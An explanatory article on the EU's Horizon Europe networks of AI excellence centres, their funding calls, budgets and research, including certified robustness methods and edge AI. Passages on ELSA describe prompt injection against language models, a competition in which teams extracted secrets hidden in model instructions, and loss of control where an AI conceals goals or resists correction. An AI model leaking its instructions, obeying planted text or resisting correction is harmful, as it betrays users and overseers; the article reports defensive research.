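# The Horizon Europe networks of AI excellence centres: ELSA, euROBIN, ELIAS, dAIEDGE and ENFIELD

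## From the first networks to the Horizon Europe calls, 2020 to 2022

The Horizon Europe networks of AI excellence centres are five research consortia funded by the European Union. ELSA and euROBIN started in 2022, and ELIAS, dAIEDGE and ENFIELD started in 2023. Each is a network of excellence, a consortium of research centres that shares a research agenda, exchanges staff and passes some of its funding on to outsiders. The first four networks, TAILOR, ELISE, HumanE AI Net and AI4Media, began in September 2020 under Horizon 2020, the EU research programme for 2014–2020. Its successor, Horizon Europe, runs from 2021 to 2027.

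The European Commission, which runs both programmes, has given much the same reason for the networks throughout. In *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, the text of the ICT-48 funding topic, it argued that Europe has many leading AI laboratories but that their efforts are scattered, and that laboratories working in isolation duplicate each other's work. Tighter networks would give Europe critical mass, meaning enough good people working on the same problem to compete internationally. The text also referred to two earlier documents, the Commission's communication on AI for Europe and a plan coordinated with the member states. Funding was also a concern. When the Commission chose the first networks in March 2020, Karger (2020), in *CLAIRE receives broad mandate and funding for shaping "AI made in Europe"*, described the EUR 50 million on offer as seed funding for much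 larger investments and noted that the United States, China and Canada were spending substantially more.

### The first networks and the ICT-48 text

TAILOR, led by Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University in Sweden, studied the foundations of trustworthy AI, focusing on combining learning, reasoning and optimisation. HumanE AI Net, led by Paul Lukowicz of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, aimed to develop systems that enhance human intelligence instead of replacing it. AI4Media, led by Yiannis Kompatsiaris of the Centre for Research and Technology Hellas in Greece, focused on the media sector. ELISE brought together machine-learning researchers, many of them from ELLIS.

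ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a selective association of machine-learning researchers and local units. CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for AI Research in Europe, is a broad association covering all of AI, and had more than 350 member groups and institutions by March 2020. It has since been renamed CAIRNE because of a trademark on the old acronym.

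CLAIRE members coordinated three of the four ICT-48 networks, and Holger Hoos, the Leiden professor who chaired CLAIRE's executive board, won the grant to coordinate between them, as reported in Leiden University's *Major win for CLAIRE in 50 million euro round of “seed funding”* (2020). That grant, VISION, was a coordination and support action, which pays for events, mapping, shared services and agenda-setting but not research. The networks, then and later, held research and innovation actions, which fund research. Ana Paiva of the University of Lisbon, who was in the leadership of both CLAIRE and TAILOR, regretted in the press release by Karger that the money reached only part of the European AI community.

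In the ICT-48 text the Commission had offered to fund up to four networks, at up to EUR 12 million each, and left the subject to the applicants within a menu of four technology areas:

- foundations of AI, such as learning and reasoning, together with trusted AI (explainable, unbiased, safe, reliable, verifiable)
- the next generation of intelligent robots
- advanced perception, and interaction with humans and environments
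- AI at the edge, meaning AI that runs on or near the device that collects the data, and hardware for AI

A network could cover one area or several. It had to write a common research agenda, show progress on use cases and involve industrial research teams. It also had to set up joint PhD programmes with industry, which the Commission hoped would become a world-recognised brand and keep researchers in Europe after their doctorates. A network could choose to pass on up to 20% of its grant to outside researchers or small companies through its own open calls, which is known as third-party funding. The topic text set no ceiling per recipient and referred applicants to the general rules of Horizon 2020. VISION won a separate strand of up to EUR 2 million for coordination.

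The networks were also to feed a shared website, the AI-on-demand platform, with their algorithms, tools and data. The Commission called it their backbone.

### From a lighthouse centre to a lighthouse of networks

The word "lighthouse" does not appear in the ICT-48 text. It came into use with the Commission's white paper on AI of 19 February 2020, three months after the ICT-48 deadline, and at that point it referred to a single centre. Research Professional News (2020) reported a plan for a high-profile centre that would coordinate European research and development. CLAIRE had been lobbying in Brussels for an AI equivalent of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and Hoos saw the plan as a step towards it. Other scientists disagreed, as the headline of Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* shows. CLAIRE's formal response to the white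 paper in June 2020 again singled out the CERN-inspired centre as an idea with considerable potential, according to AIhub's *CLAIRE endorses EU plan for AI and makes 10 key recommendations* (2020).

By 2021 the Commission was using the term "AI lighthouse" differently. The European Commission's *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*, the text of the first Horizon Europe topic for an AI network, describes the European AI lighthouse as consisting of "key pillars", each a network of excellence specialising in one subject where Europe could lead the world. The Commission dated the start of the initiative back to ICT-48, which made the first networks pillars after the fact. The definition includes no site, staff or budget beyond the networks' own grants, so the lighthouse was a common name for a series of consortia rather than the CERN some had wanted.

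### Three topics in two years

A Horizon Europe work programme lists topics that consortia can bid on, each with its own budget and conditions. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2021-2022* (2021) contained three topics for networks of excellence.

The 2021 topic on AI, HUMAN-01-03, offered EUR 9 million for one network, and this time the Commission chose the subject, safe and secure AI. It wanted AI researchers to work with safety engineers and cybersecurity specialists on systems that are safe and secure by design. The network had to cover at least technical robustness, including standard ways of measuring it; privacy-preserving techniques; and human oversight, including explanations clear enough for a person to detect, prevent or recover from harm. The focus was on research, but the results were also meant to contribute to standards and certification.

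HUMAN-01-03 added conditions that ICT-48 had lacked. Work was to start at technology readiness level (TRL) 2–3, roughly a concept or a first proof of it, and reach TRL 4–5, where a technology works in the laboratory or in a realistic setting. The TRL scale runs from 1 (basic principle) to 9 (proven in use). In addition, no third party could receive more than EUR 60,000 over the life of the grant. Third-party funding could again take up to 20% of the budget, so a EUR 9 million network that used the whole share would need at least 30 recipients. The cap favoured many small projects over a few substantial ones. HUMAN-01-03 also dropped the joint PhD programmes with industry, which did not return in either of the other two topics.

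The robotics topic, DIGITAL-EMERGING-01-12, closed on the same day in October 2021 and had EUR 11.5 million, again for one network. It had the same TRL target and ceiling per recipient. The European Commission's *European Network of Excellence Centres in Robotics (RIA)* does not include the lighthouse, and it puts more weight on people outside the laboratory. The Commission asked for strong links with industry and, where relevant, with trade unions and civil society, and it encouraged engineers to work with social scientists on whether people would accept the robots. The lighthouse may be missing because the topic belonged to a different part of the work programme, on emerging technologies and competitiveness.

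For 2022 the Commission planned three networks at around EUR 11.5 million each, EUR 34.5 million in all. Proposals could address one of two subjects. The first, "Next Generation AI", covered foundational research, such as new algorithms and architectures, hybrid methods and learning from less data. The second was any priority that earlier networks had not covered in the research agenda of the public-private AI, Data and Robotics Partnership. To keep the second subject from losing out, the work programme of August 2021 reserved a grant for the best proposal under each subject, if it passed the quality thresholds.

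This topic's number, deadline and wording changed between its first publication and its opening. It was first numbered HUMAN-01-02, with a deadline in April 2022. Business Finland's *Cluster 4* (2022) shows that by January it had become HUMAN-02-02, with a deadline in November. In August 2021 the Commission had written that the selected proposals would maximise the coverage of the portfolio of networks, which reads like a task for those selecting them. The final version, the European Commission's *European Network of AI Excellence Centres* (2022), required applicants to demonstrate how they would complement the earlier networks and extend their coverage, and to plan for releasing the data and software that others would need to repeat their experiments.

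| | ICT-48 (2020) | HUMAN-01-03 (2021) | DIGITAL-EMERGING-01-12 (2021) | HUMAN-02-02 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the subject | Applicants, from a menu of four areas | Commission: safe and secure AI | Commission: robotics | Applicants, within two broad subjects |
| Budget for networks | EUR 48 million, up to four grants | EUR 9 million, one grant | EUR 11.5 million, one grant | EUR 34.5 million, three grants |
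| Stated purpose | "Strategic autonomy" | "Open strategic autonomy"; a new pillar of the lighthouse | "Open strategic autonomy"; no mention of the lighthouse | "Open strategic autonomy"; building up the lighthouse |
| TRL at the end | No target | 4–5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |
| Ceiling per third party | None in the topic text | EUR 60,000 | EUR 60,000 | EUR 60,000 |
| Duty towards earlier networks | None; there were none | Complement the ICT-48 projects, with tasks set aside for it | Same as HUMAN-01-03 | Same, plus proof of how the proposal extends coverage |
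| Coordination | Own strand, up to EUR 2 million | Through a separate, wider topic | Through the same wider topic | Through the same wider topic |

The added word "open" in the table follows the general language of Horizon Europe. The Commission wanted Europe to be able to supply its own critical technologies, and in the introduction to the work programme it denied that this was protectionism. Coordination changed in substance. ICT-48 funded one project whose main task was to link the networks. In Horizon Europe that task fell to a EUR 13 million topic for the whole field of AI, data and robotics, which also had to fund awareness-raising, standardisation and the AI-on-demand platform, with around EUR 9 million intended for the platform alone. Every network had to reserve some effort for working with the resulting projects, but no grant was dedicated to linking the networks.

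The three topics offered a total of EUR 55 million for five networks, compared with EUR 48 million for the first four. The average grant on offer fell from EUR 12 million to EUR 11 million and came with more conditions.

### How much competition there was

Fourteen consortia bid for the four ICT-48 networks and two for the coordination grant, according to *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, a page where Ideal-ist, a network of national funding advisers, collects the Commission's notices. For 2021, Ideal-ist's pages *European Network of AI Excellence Centres* and *European Network of Excellence Centres in Robotics (RIA)* list only two proposals for each topic. Another Ideal-ist page, also titled *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*, lists thirteen proposals for 2022, of which the Commission funded three.

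Ordinary research topics drew far more proposals than the networks did. In the same 2021 calls, 38 consortia bid for EUR 36 million on trustworthy AI, and 64 bid for EUR 44.5 million on robot cognition. In 2022 a neighbouring topic, AI for human empowerment, drew 115 proposals for about four grants, a one in 29 chance of success. Network proposals had a one in two chance in 2021 and roughly a one in four chance in 2022.

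The number of proposals is not enough to tell whether the 2021 networks went to insiders. Under the usual rule, as given by Business Finland, three independent participants from three different countries can form a consortium. In practice, an applicant had to bring together leading centres from across Europe, and the number of such centres is limited. Rival groups also have good reason to merge before the deadline when there is only one grant to win. Two proposals may therefore have included most of the strong laboratories in a field, or they may have come from two closed circles. It is also unclear how serious the losing bids were, because the Commission reported that 137 of the 206 proposals in the wider call containing HUMAN-01-03 passed the quality thresholds but gave no breakdown by topic.

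The jump from two proposals to thirteen is also smaller than it looks, because proposals per grant on offer rose only from two to a little over four, close to the three and a half of ICT-48. The wider choice of subject probably explains some of that rise. Applicants may also have had more time to prepare, since a version of the 2022 text had been public for about fifteen months before the deadline. The counts establish only that a network on a prescribed subject attracted few bidders, and that the chance of winning one was much better than in ordinary research topics.

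### Filling gaps or setting priorities

ICT-48 listed both robots and AI at the edge among its topics, and both later received networks of their own. The Horizon Europe calls can therefore be read as finishing what ICT-48 had begun. The first selection partly supports this reading, since none of the four networks chosen had robots or edge hardware as its main subject. TAILOR and ELISE fell under foundations and trusted AI, HumanE AI Net fell under interaction with humans, and AI4Media covered a sector that ICT-48 had not listed as such.

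The reading fits robotics well, though the evidence is circumstantial. The previous selection had left robotics without a network, and the Commission then prescribed the subject in the first Horizon Europe round. Its stated reasons were that robotics matters to Europe's autonomy and that robotics research, too, is scattered, not that the field lacked a network. The published counts do not show whether any of the ten losing ICT-48 networks had proposed robotics.

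Safe and secure AI was a new priority rather than a gap in what the Commission already funded. Safety, reliability and verifiability were already listed under trusted AI, and TAILOR was already working on the foundations of trustworthy AI. The Commission picked out one part of this subject, brought in safety engineers and security specialists, and tied the work to standards and certification. Safe and secure AI was the only later subject that the Commission chose itself and that was close to an existing network's work. The "Next Generation AI" half of the 2022 topic also overlapped with earlier work, since TAILOR had covered hybrid methods and the combination of reasoning with learning from the start.

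The idea for an edge AI network came from the dAIEDGE consortium, not the European Commission. The Commission's record lists HUMAN-02-02 as dAIEDGE's funding topic, and the 2022 call text does not name edge AI as a subject. The consortium had to show what the earlier networks had left uncovered, and edge AI filled such a gap.

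## ELSA and euROBIN, from 2022

ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, is the network the Commission funded under its 2021 topic on safe and secure AI. Its researchers mainly try to prove that a system will keep behaving correctly under a specified kind of attack or disturbance. euROBIN, the robotics network, is best known for a type of robot competition that rewards teams for sharing their software.

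### ELSA's members, money and dates

Mario Fritz of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken coordinated ELSA, which started on 1 September 2022. The 26 founding members listed in ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022) include universities such as Oxford and Helsinki, research institutes such as the Max Planck Society, and companies such as NVIDIA and the defence group Leonardo. The EU contributed EUR 7,434,059, according to *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI* on Finland's national research portal, Research.fi. About EUR 2.5 million more came from the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The seven members based there received no EU money, and CORDIS, the EU's database of funded projects, lists them as partners that take part without signing the grant agreement. CISPA's share was EUR 3.4 million, or 46% of the EU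 grant. This share may include money for the companies and travelling researchers the network supported.

The grant was due to end in August 2025. ELSA had already asked for at least one more year in its report on the first eighteen months, and the Commission agreed to twelve months, as Engel (2025) announced for CISPA in *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026*. Later that year fifteen more institutions joined, bringing the total above 40. ELLIS Unit Modena's *ELSA Network Expands with Fifteen New Members* lists them. The founders had come from eight countries, and the new members added Austria, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Ukraine, which made the network less western European. All fifteen were affiliated with ELLIS, on which ELSA had built from the start, so the network still did not reach far beyond its original community.

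### Three research programmes

ELSA organised its research into three programmes, based on the three subjects the Commission had required. Each programme has a "grand challenge", and six use cases connect the research to applications. ELSA's *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023), the network's strategic research agenda, assigns the use cases as follows.

| Programme | Grand challenge | Use cases |
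|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness guarantees and certification | Autonomous driving, cybersecurity |
| Privacy-preserving techniques and infrastructures | Private and robust collaborative learning at scale | Health, robotics, document intelligence |
| Human agency and oversight | Human-in-the-loop decision making, with governance that ensures meaningful oversight | Robotics, multimedia |

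In the robustness programme's driving use case, researchers compare how well cars' vision systems cope with sun glare, dirty sensors, or an unfamiliar city or type of object. The cybersecurity use case concerns programs that detect malicious Android apps. These detectors get worse as malware changes, and attackers can evade them with small modifications.

The privacy programme studies how organisations can train a model together without pooling their data. In federated learning, each participant trains the model on its own data and shares only the resulting updates. Those updates can still leak information, so ELSA's researchers combine the method with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the result can change when one person's data changes. They also aim to make the training work even when some participants deliberately send bad updates.

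These aims conflict. Honest participants with unusual data can look like saboteurs, and encryption that hides individual updates also hides harmful ones. In robots, the noise added to protect privacy can make movements less accurate and therefore less safe. Document intelligence, the automated reading of invoices and similar papers, raises the question of whose data the limit should protect. Protecting only a single document is probably too weak, but protecting everything a large supplier has sent may leave the model too little to learn from.

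The oversight programme brings computer scientists together with lawyers and ethicists. Its technical side is interpretability, meaning methods that let people understand why a model produced an output. On the legal side, ELSA questioned the heavy reliance of the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, on technical standards and certification by private bodies. It called the effectiveness of these measures unproven and their democratic accountability questionable.

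### What ELSA means by "safe"

ELSA took its idea of safety from cybersecurity. Researchers define a threat model, a formal statement of what an attacker can do, and then try to prove that no attacker within those limits can succeed. The usual alternative is to build a defence and replace it when someone breaks it. ELSA considers this cycle unsustainable because any promise of safety holds only until the next successful attack.

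In the agenda, ELSA acknowledges that proof has limits: a guarantee is only as good as its threat model, and a system that satisfies a strict guarantee may perform too poorly to be useful. Where proof is insufficient, ELSA recommends systematic testing, backup systems and monitoring during use, but warns that no amount of testing can cover every traffic situation a car might meet. It also expects trade-offs between goals that policy documents list side by side, such as privacy and fairness.

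ELSA applied for its grant before the release of ChatGPT, and its August 2023 agenda covers large language models in a separate case study. The main concern is that these models cannot reliably tell instructions from data. If a model reads a web page or an e-mail for a user, text planted by an outsider can redirect it. ELSA also warns that models memorise parts of their training data and that companies hosting models can see whatever users type into them. It doubts that training on human feedback will solve the problem of misuse, and cites theoretical work on the limits of such alignment.

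ELSA's agenda therefore treats general-purpose models mainly as insecure software. It mentions the debate about artificial general intelligence and alignment in one sentence, which says that the debate deserves attention but limits the agenda to the imminent risks of current technology. A section on human control says that machines must remain "our servants and not our masters", and lists the obstacles as opacity, speed, scale and the number of organisations involved in building a system. In AI safety, loss of control usually means that a capable system pursues goals its developers did not intend and conceals this or resists correction. The agenda sets no research challenge on this. ELSA's method would allow one, since a threat model can name the AI system itself as the adversary, but the adversaries in the agenda are people, and the other hazards are things like bad weather and changing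 data.

### Randomized smoothing, a worked example

The agenda's example of a method with a guarantee is randomized smoothing. It defends image classifiers against changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice but make the classifier give a different answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved exactly how much protection the method gives in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their work predates ELSA, whose researchers have built on it.

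The method turns any classifier f into a more stable one, g. To classify an image x, a computer makes many copies of it, adds random Gaussian noise of strength σ to every pixel of each copy, and runs f on all of them. The answer of g is the class that f chooses most often. Suppose f chooses the top class with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every altered image whose distance from x is less than

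R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, an attacker limited to changes of this size could change one pixel by 163 steps or a thousand pixels by about 5 steps each. No change within that limit can alter g's answer.

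The proof uses the worst possible classifier. Altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Among all classifiers that give the top class with probability 0.9 on the original cloud, the one whose probability drops most after the shift has a straight boundary at right angles to the shift. For a shift of length d, that probability falls to Φ(1.28 − d/σ). At d = 0.5 it is still 61%, so the top class stays the same. At d = 0.7 it is 45%, and the other class becomes more likely. The two classes are equally likely at d = 0.64, which is the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about f.

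More noise increases R, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. With the noise level best suited to a radius of 0.5, the classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images and provably right on 49% under attack. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 44% and 12%. The probabilities have to be estimated by sampling, so each certificate requires running the classifier many times and holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

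A small Euclidean distance is also a narrow threat model. Snow on a road sign or a shift in the camera's position changes an image by far more than 0.64. ELSA's agenda lists guarantees for such realistic changes, and for larger networks, among the open problems.

### Certifying explanations

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025), partly funded by ELSA and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, applied the method to attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a classifier's decision. A doctor might use one to check that the decision was based on the tumour and not on a label on the scan. But a tiny change to the image can greatly alter the map without changing the decision. Earlier work had certified only a similarity score for the whole map, so users could not tell which parts to trust.

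Anani and colleagues simplified the map so that the older theory applied. They ranked the pixels, labelled the top K% important and the rest unimportant, and repeated this on 100 noisy copies of each image. The method certified a pixel's label if the pixel kept it with a probability above a threshold τ, and otherwise abstained. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(τ), the two-class form of the formula above. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.10, roughly a sixth of that in the worked example.

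They compared twelve attribution methods on five image classifiers, using 100 ImageNet photographs. RISE and LRP stood out at the level of input pixels. RISE covers random parts of an image and records how the classifier's output changes, while LRP traces the output score back through the layers of the network. Most methods that rely on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, had almost no certifiable pixels at that level.

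The researchers also checked whether the certified pixels were the relevant ones. They put four photographs of different classes into a grid and counted how many of the certified pixels fell in the right photograph. RISE and LRP did well again, with near-perfect scores when only the top 10% of pixels counted as important. The check was needed because two gradient methods, when applied to the network's last layer, produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. This gave them very high certification rates but location scores no better than chance.

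This adds a guarantee to the oversight programme, where guarantees are rare. It guarantees that the smoothed map, rather than the original, is stable under very small changes. The experiments used photographs that the classifiers had recognised with high confidence, so harder images may give worse results. The experiments also did not test whether people make better decisions with certified maps.

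### Benchmarks and the 2024 competition

ELSA has run a public benchmarks platform since June 2023, with data and measures for all six use cases, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. Researchers can download the data, submit results and enter competitions. ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* describes one held in April 2025 at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Two tracks tested detectors against deliberate evasion, and a third tested them against gradual changes in malware. ELSA wanted to learn whether detectors that withstand evasion also cope better with these changes.

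The best-documented competition with ELSA support took place at the same conference a year earlier and concerned language models. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) describe in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* how the organisers hid a short secret in the instructions given to a model. Teams first built defences to stop the model from revealing the secret, using extra instructions and output filters. They then tried to extract the secrets behind each other's defences. The organisers also tested whether a defended model still answered ordinary questions, because a model could protect its secret by refusing every request but would then be useless.

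The competition had 163 registered teams, which submitted 72 defences, and 44 of these passed the usefulness test. Attackers held 137,063 conversations with the defended models. Only 4% of the conversations led to a correct guess, but attackers broke every defence at least once.

These two results show why ELSA cares about the worst case. Even if a defence holds in 96% of conversations, an attacker can keep trying. The defenders also had an unusually easy task, since they knew exactly which six characters to protect. A company that wants to keep a model from revealing anything confidential about its customers has no exact list of what to protect. However, the competition tested only instructions and filters, on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. It did not test defences that retrain a model or inspect its internal workings. ELSA paid for part of the research and for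 travel grants, and the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for the prizes. The organisers released the conversations and the software for others to use.

### Companies, papers and policy work

ELSA passed on part of its grant to small companies through two industry calls. By June 2025, twelve companies had each received the maximum of EUR 60,000, according to *European Research Network of Excellence “ELSA” Extended until August 2026*, a press release from the Computer Vision Center (CVC) near Barcelona, a founding member of the network. Together they received EUR 720,000, which is about a tenth of the EU grant and half of what the rules permitted. For the first call, CORDIS records 81 applications and six selected companies. CISPA later mentioned five start-ups that had worked with the network's researchers for six months, so one may have dropped out.

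The publication figures are ELSA's own and are slightly inconsistent. The network reported more than 120 open-access publications by February 2024 and over 220 papers by June 2025. In an April 2026 presentation, it gave "more than 200", probably an older or more cautious rounding, with 80% in top venues. More importantly, the 2025 count includes all papers that acknowledge ELSA, and many of these had other funders too. The competition paper, for example, was also funded by the German research ministry. The counts therefore show how much research was connected with the network, but are weak evidence of how much would have happened without it.

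In the same presentation, ELSA lists its advice to policymakers, including an independent expert study on Article 50 of the AI Act. Among other things, that article requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. The European Commission used such studies to prepare a code of practice. The Commission's *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026) contains one study on text, one on audio, and one on images and video. ELSA does not specify which of these, if any, it means.

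Other items on ELSA's list concern risks that its 2023 agenda had left aside. The EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, held workshops on how to evaluate such models for systemic risk. ELSA contributed to a panel on loss of control at one workshop and gave a talk at another on cybersecurity lessons that AI developers had failed to learn. It also worked with SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, on an "uplift" study of cyber risk, which measures how much more an attacker can do with an AI system than without one. ELSA lists no results for the study, and a panel is a much smaller commitment than a research programme. Still, the list suggests that by 2026 policymakers were asking ELSA's researchers about dangers that the network had not been set up to study.

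### euROBIN and its coopetitions

euROBIN differs from the other networks in how it tries to get laboratories to use each other's work. Its members hold "coopetitions", which combine cooperation and competition.

In a coopetition, as the European Commission's *Networks of Excellence* explains, teams divide their software into modules and share them through a common repository called EuroCore. A team earns credit for how well its modules perform on its own robot and for how well they perform for other teams that reuse them. Teams therefore have a reason to share their best software, whereas in an ordinary robot competition they have a reason to keep it to themselves. For example, a team with an excellent module for grasping objects can gain from a rival's success with it, and the rival gains time to work on something else.

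The scoring rule responds directly to the Commission's complaint about scattered laboratories by giving them a reason to coordinate beyond a shared research agenda. It also provides a test often missing from robotics papers. Software that works on one robot may depend on that robot's particular arm, camera or laboratory, and a second team can show that it doesn't by getting it to run on a different machine.

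The weight given to reuse affects what teams develop and share. Teams will still hold back their best modules if reuse counts for little, but too much weight may lead them to choose simple tools that everyone needs over harder research that few can use yet. Rewarding reuse also favours teams whose robots resemble those of other teams. The European Commission presents the coopetitions as a prime example of what collaboration can do for robotics and credits them with measurable progress, but it gives no measurements. The most useful measurement would be the number of EuroCore modules used by teams outside the laboratory that developed them.

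## ELIAS, dAIEDGE and ENFIELD, from 2023

The Commission chose ELIAS, dAIEDGE and ENFIELD from the thirteen proposals submitted for its 2022 topic, and all three started on 1 September 2023. ELIAS works on AI and sustainability, dAIEDGE on AI that runs on small devices, and ENFIELD on four broad subjects that include energy-efficient AI and privacy. Their remits are wider than that of ELSA, whose whole subject was safety, but all three promise "trustworthy" AI. Their papers and deliverables give some idea of how much work they put into it.

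| | ELIAS | dAIEDGE | ENFIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | University of Trento, Italy (Nicu Sebe) | German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, DFKI (Alain Pagani) | Norwegian University of Science and Technology, NTNU |
| Partners | 35 in 17 countries | 36 in 12 or 15 countries | 30 in 18 countries |
| EU grant | About EUR 11 million | EUR 10,746,872 | About EUR 11.3 million |
| Listed end date | 31 August 2027 | 31 August 2026 | August 2026 |

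Of the three grants, only dAIEDGE's is known to the exact euro, from CORDIS's *A network of excellence for distributed, trustworthy, efficient and scalable AI*. Two ELIAS partners publish different sums for their network. FBK's *ELIAS* gives EUR 10,934,075, and ELLIS Unit Freiburg's *ELIAS* gives EUR 11,030,575. For ENFIELD, the European Science Foundation (ESF) gives total costs of EUR 11,262,750. Grants of this type normally cover all eligible costs, so the EU's share should be close to that total. Sources also differ on the number of countries in dAIEDGE. *Multi-Partner Project*, by Pagani, Cano and colleagues (2026), gives twelve, and EPoSS and INSIDE's *The Future of Innovation in Edge AI* (2025) gives fifteen.

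### ELIAS: planet, society and individual

ELIAS, the European Lighthouse of AI for Sustainability, uses "sustainability" to mean more than environmental sustainability. According to CORDIS's *European Lighthouse of AI for Sustainability*, its research has three levels. For the planet, researchers try to reduce the computing power AI needs and use AI to model physical and chemical systems. For society, they model the effects of policy decisions. For the individual, they work on systems that respect people's preferences and rights, and the network includes trustworthy AI at this level.

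One technique at the planet level is to replace a slow computation, such as a climate simulation, with a fast approximation. Researchers run the simulation many times with different inputs, train a model on the results and use the model instead. Suppose one run takes an hour, training requires 1,000 runs and the trained model produces a result in a second. Testing 100,000 scenarios would take 100,000 hours with the simulation but about 1,028 hours with the model, nearly all of them spent on the training runs. Anyone with fewer than 1,000 scenarios to test would save no time. The model is also reliable only for conditions similar to those it was trained on, which is a problem in climate research because the most important cases may be ones that have never occurred.

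CORDIS credits ELIAS's methods with "solid mathematical guarantees" but does not name any. Its account covers the project's first year, to August 2024, and includes no measured savings in time or energy. Most of the success measures it lists are counts of collaborations, publications, patents and deployed technologies, and none of them would show whether AI had become more sustainable or trustworthy.

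The seven use cases that ELLIS named in ELIAS's first call for outside projects give a rough idea of the balance between the levels. Building optimisation, forecasting the state of vegetation and the discovery of new materials clearly concern the planet, and the monitoring of virtual infrastructure probably does too. One use case, on misinformed perceptions of migrants, concerns society. The other two, user-centric advertising and personalised "co-piloting" systems, concern the individual. At most two of the seven are therefore mainly about trustworthy AI in ELIAS's own sense, which is closer to consumer rights than to ELSA's proofs against attackers. Robustness and interpretability are also part of the other work, according to CORDIS, but the use cases are mainly applications.

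ELIAS puts much of its effort into training and mobility for researchers. It added a sustainability track to the ELLIS PhD programme, in which supervisors from different disciplines can supervise a student together. Its mobility programme pays PhD students and postdocs based in Europe to visit a university or company in the ELLIS and ELIAS networks. According to ELLIS, they can apply at any time of year.

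ELIAS puts more emphasis on supporting start-ups than ELSA does. Its "sciencepreneurship" track offers summer schools, competitions, company internships and awards for academics who start businesses. The ELIAS Alliance links local groups of researchers, founders and companies. It started with 12 groups, and ELIAS opened a first call for new ones in July 2024.

ELIAS has given little money to outside projects through its open calls. The first call offered up to EUR 60,000 per project for six months of work, and ELIAS selected four winners. A second call opened on 27 February 2026 for four more small companies, start-ups or non-profits, according to DevelopmentAid's *ELIAS* (2026). Eight projects at the maximum would cost EUR 480,000, or about 4% of the grant, while the topic allowed up to 20%. This total excludes the mobility programme.

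ELIAS is the only one of the three whose listed end date has not passed. *ELIAS*, a page by IRCAI, a research centre in Slovenia, gives the date as 31 August 2027. In autumn 2026 the network was preparing its main training event, the second winter school with ELLIS, which will take place in Brunico in the Italian Alps from 25 to 29 January 2027. Most places will go to doctoral students and postdocs, and about 30% of the scientific programme will be posters and discussion, so that participants get feedback on their own work. ELIAS had not announced the speakers by October. The theme is multimodal learning, which means models that combine text, images and other kinds of data. The school will focus on foundation models, robotics and sustainability, the last of which is the network's own subject.

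The network's scientific membership is still tied to ELLIS. An institution can join the ELIAS Virtual Centre of Excellence, a distributed group of institutes, only if it already belongs to an ELLIS unit. The University of Freiburg, one of the new members, met that condition. ELIAS has tried to include under-represented countries, but under this rule it can only admit institutions in places where ELLIS already has a unit.

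### dAIEDGE: AI on small devices

Most large AI models run in data centres. dAIEDGE works on models that run at the edge, for example in a camera, a satellite or a factory robot. This avoids the delay of sending data away and waiting for an answer. In one dAIEDGE project, roadside cameras detect pedestrians and cyclists whom a motorcyclist cannot see and send a warning to a display in the rider's helmet. The target delay is under 150 milliseconds, in which time a motorcycle at 50 km/h travels about two metres. Keeping the data local also helps privacy, since images of passers-by need not go to a data centre.

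In return, engineers have to work with little memory and power. A model with 1.5 million weights, the numbers it learns in training, takes up 6 megabytes if each weight is stored in the usual 32 bits (4 bytes). That is too much for a microcontroller with 2 megabytes of storage, but with 8-bit weights the same model takes up 1.5 megabytes and fits.

The saving comes from rounding the weights, known as quantisation. If all the weights lie between −1 and 1, an engineer can multiply each by 127 and round to the nearest whole number. A weight of 0.3 becomes 38, which the device converts back to 0.2992. No weight changes by more than about 0.004, but the small errors add up across millions of multiplications, so engineers have to test whether the smaller model still performs its task.

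Satellite monitoring of drifting sea ice is a more demanding case. Ships need ice maps quickly, and sending radar data to the ground first causes delays. A group in dAIEDGE built a processing chain that could run on board the satellite. It turns the radar echoes into an image, then uses a neural network to classify the ice. The researchers pruned the network by removing 70% of its weights and stored the rest in 8 bits each. Each remaining weight takes up a quarter of its original space, so the network needs as little as 7.5% of the original storage, plus the space to record which weights are left.

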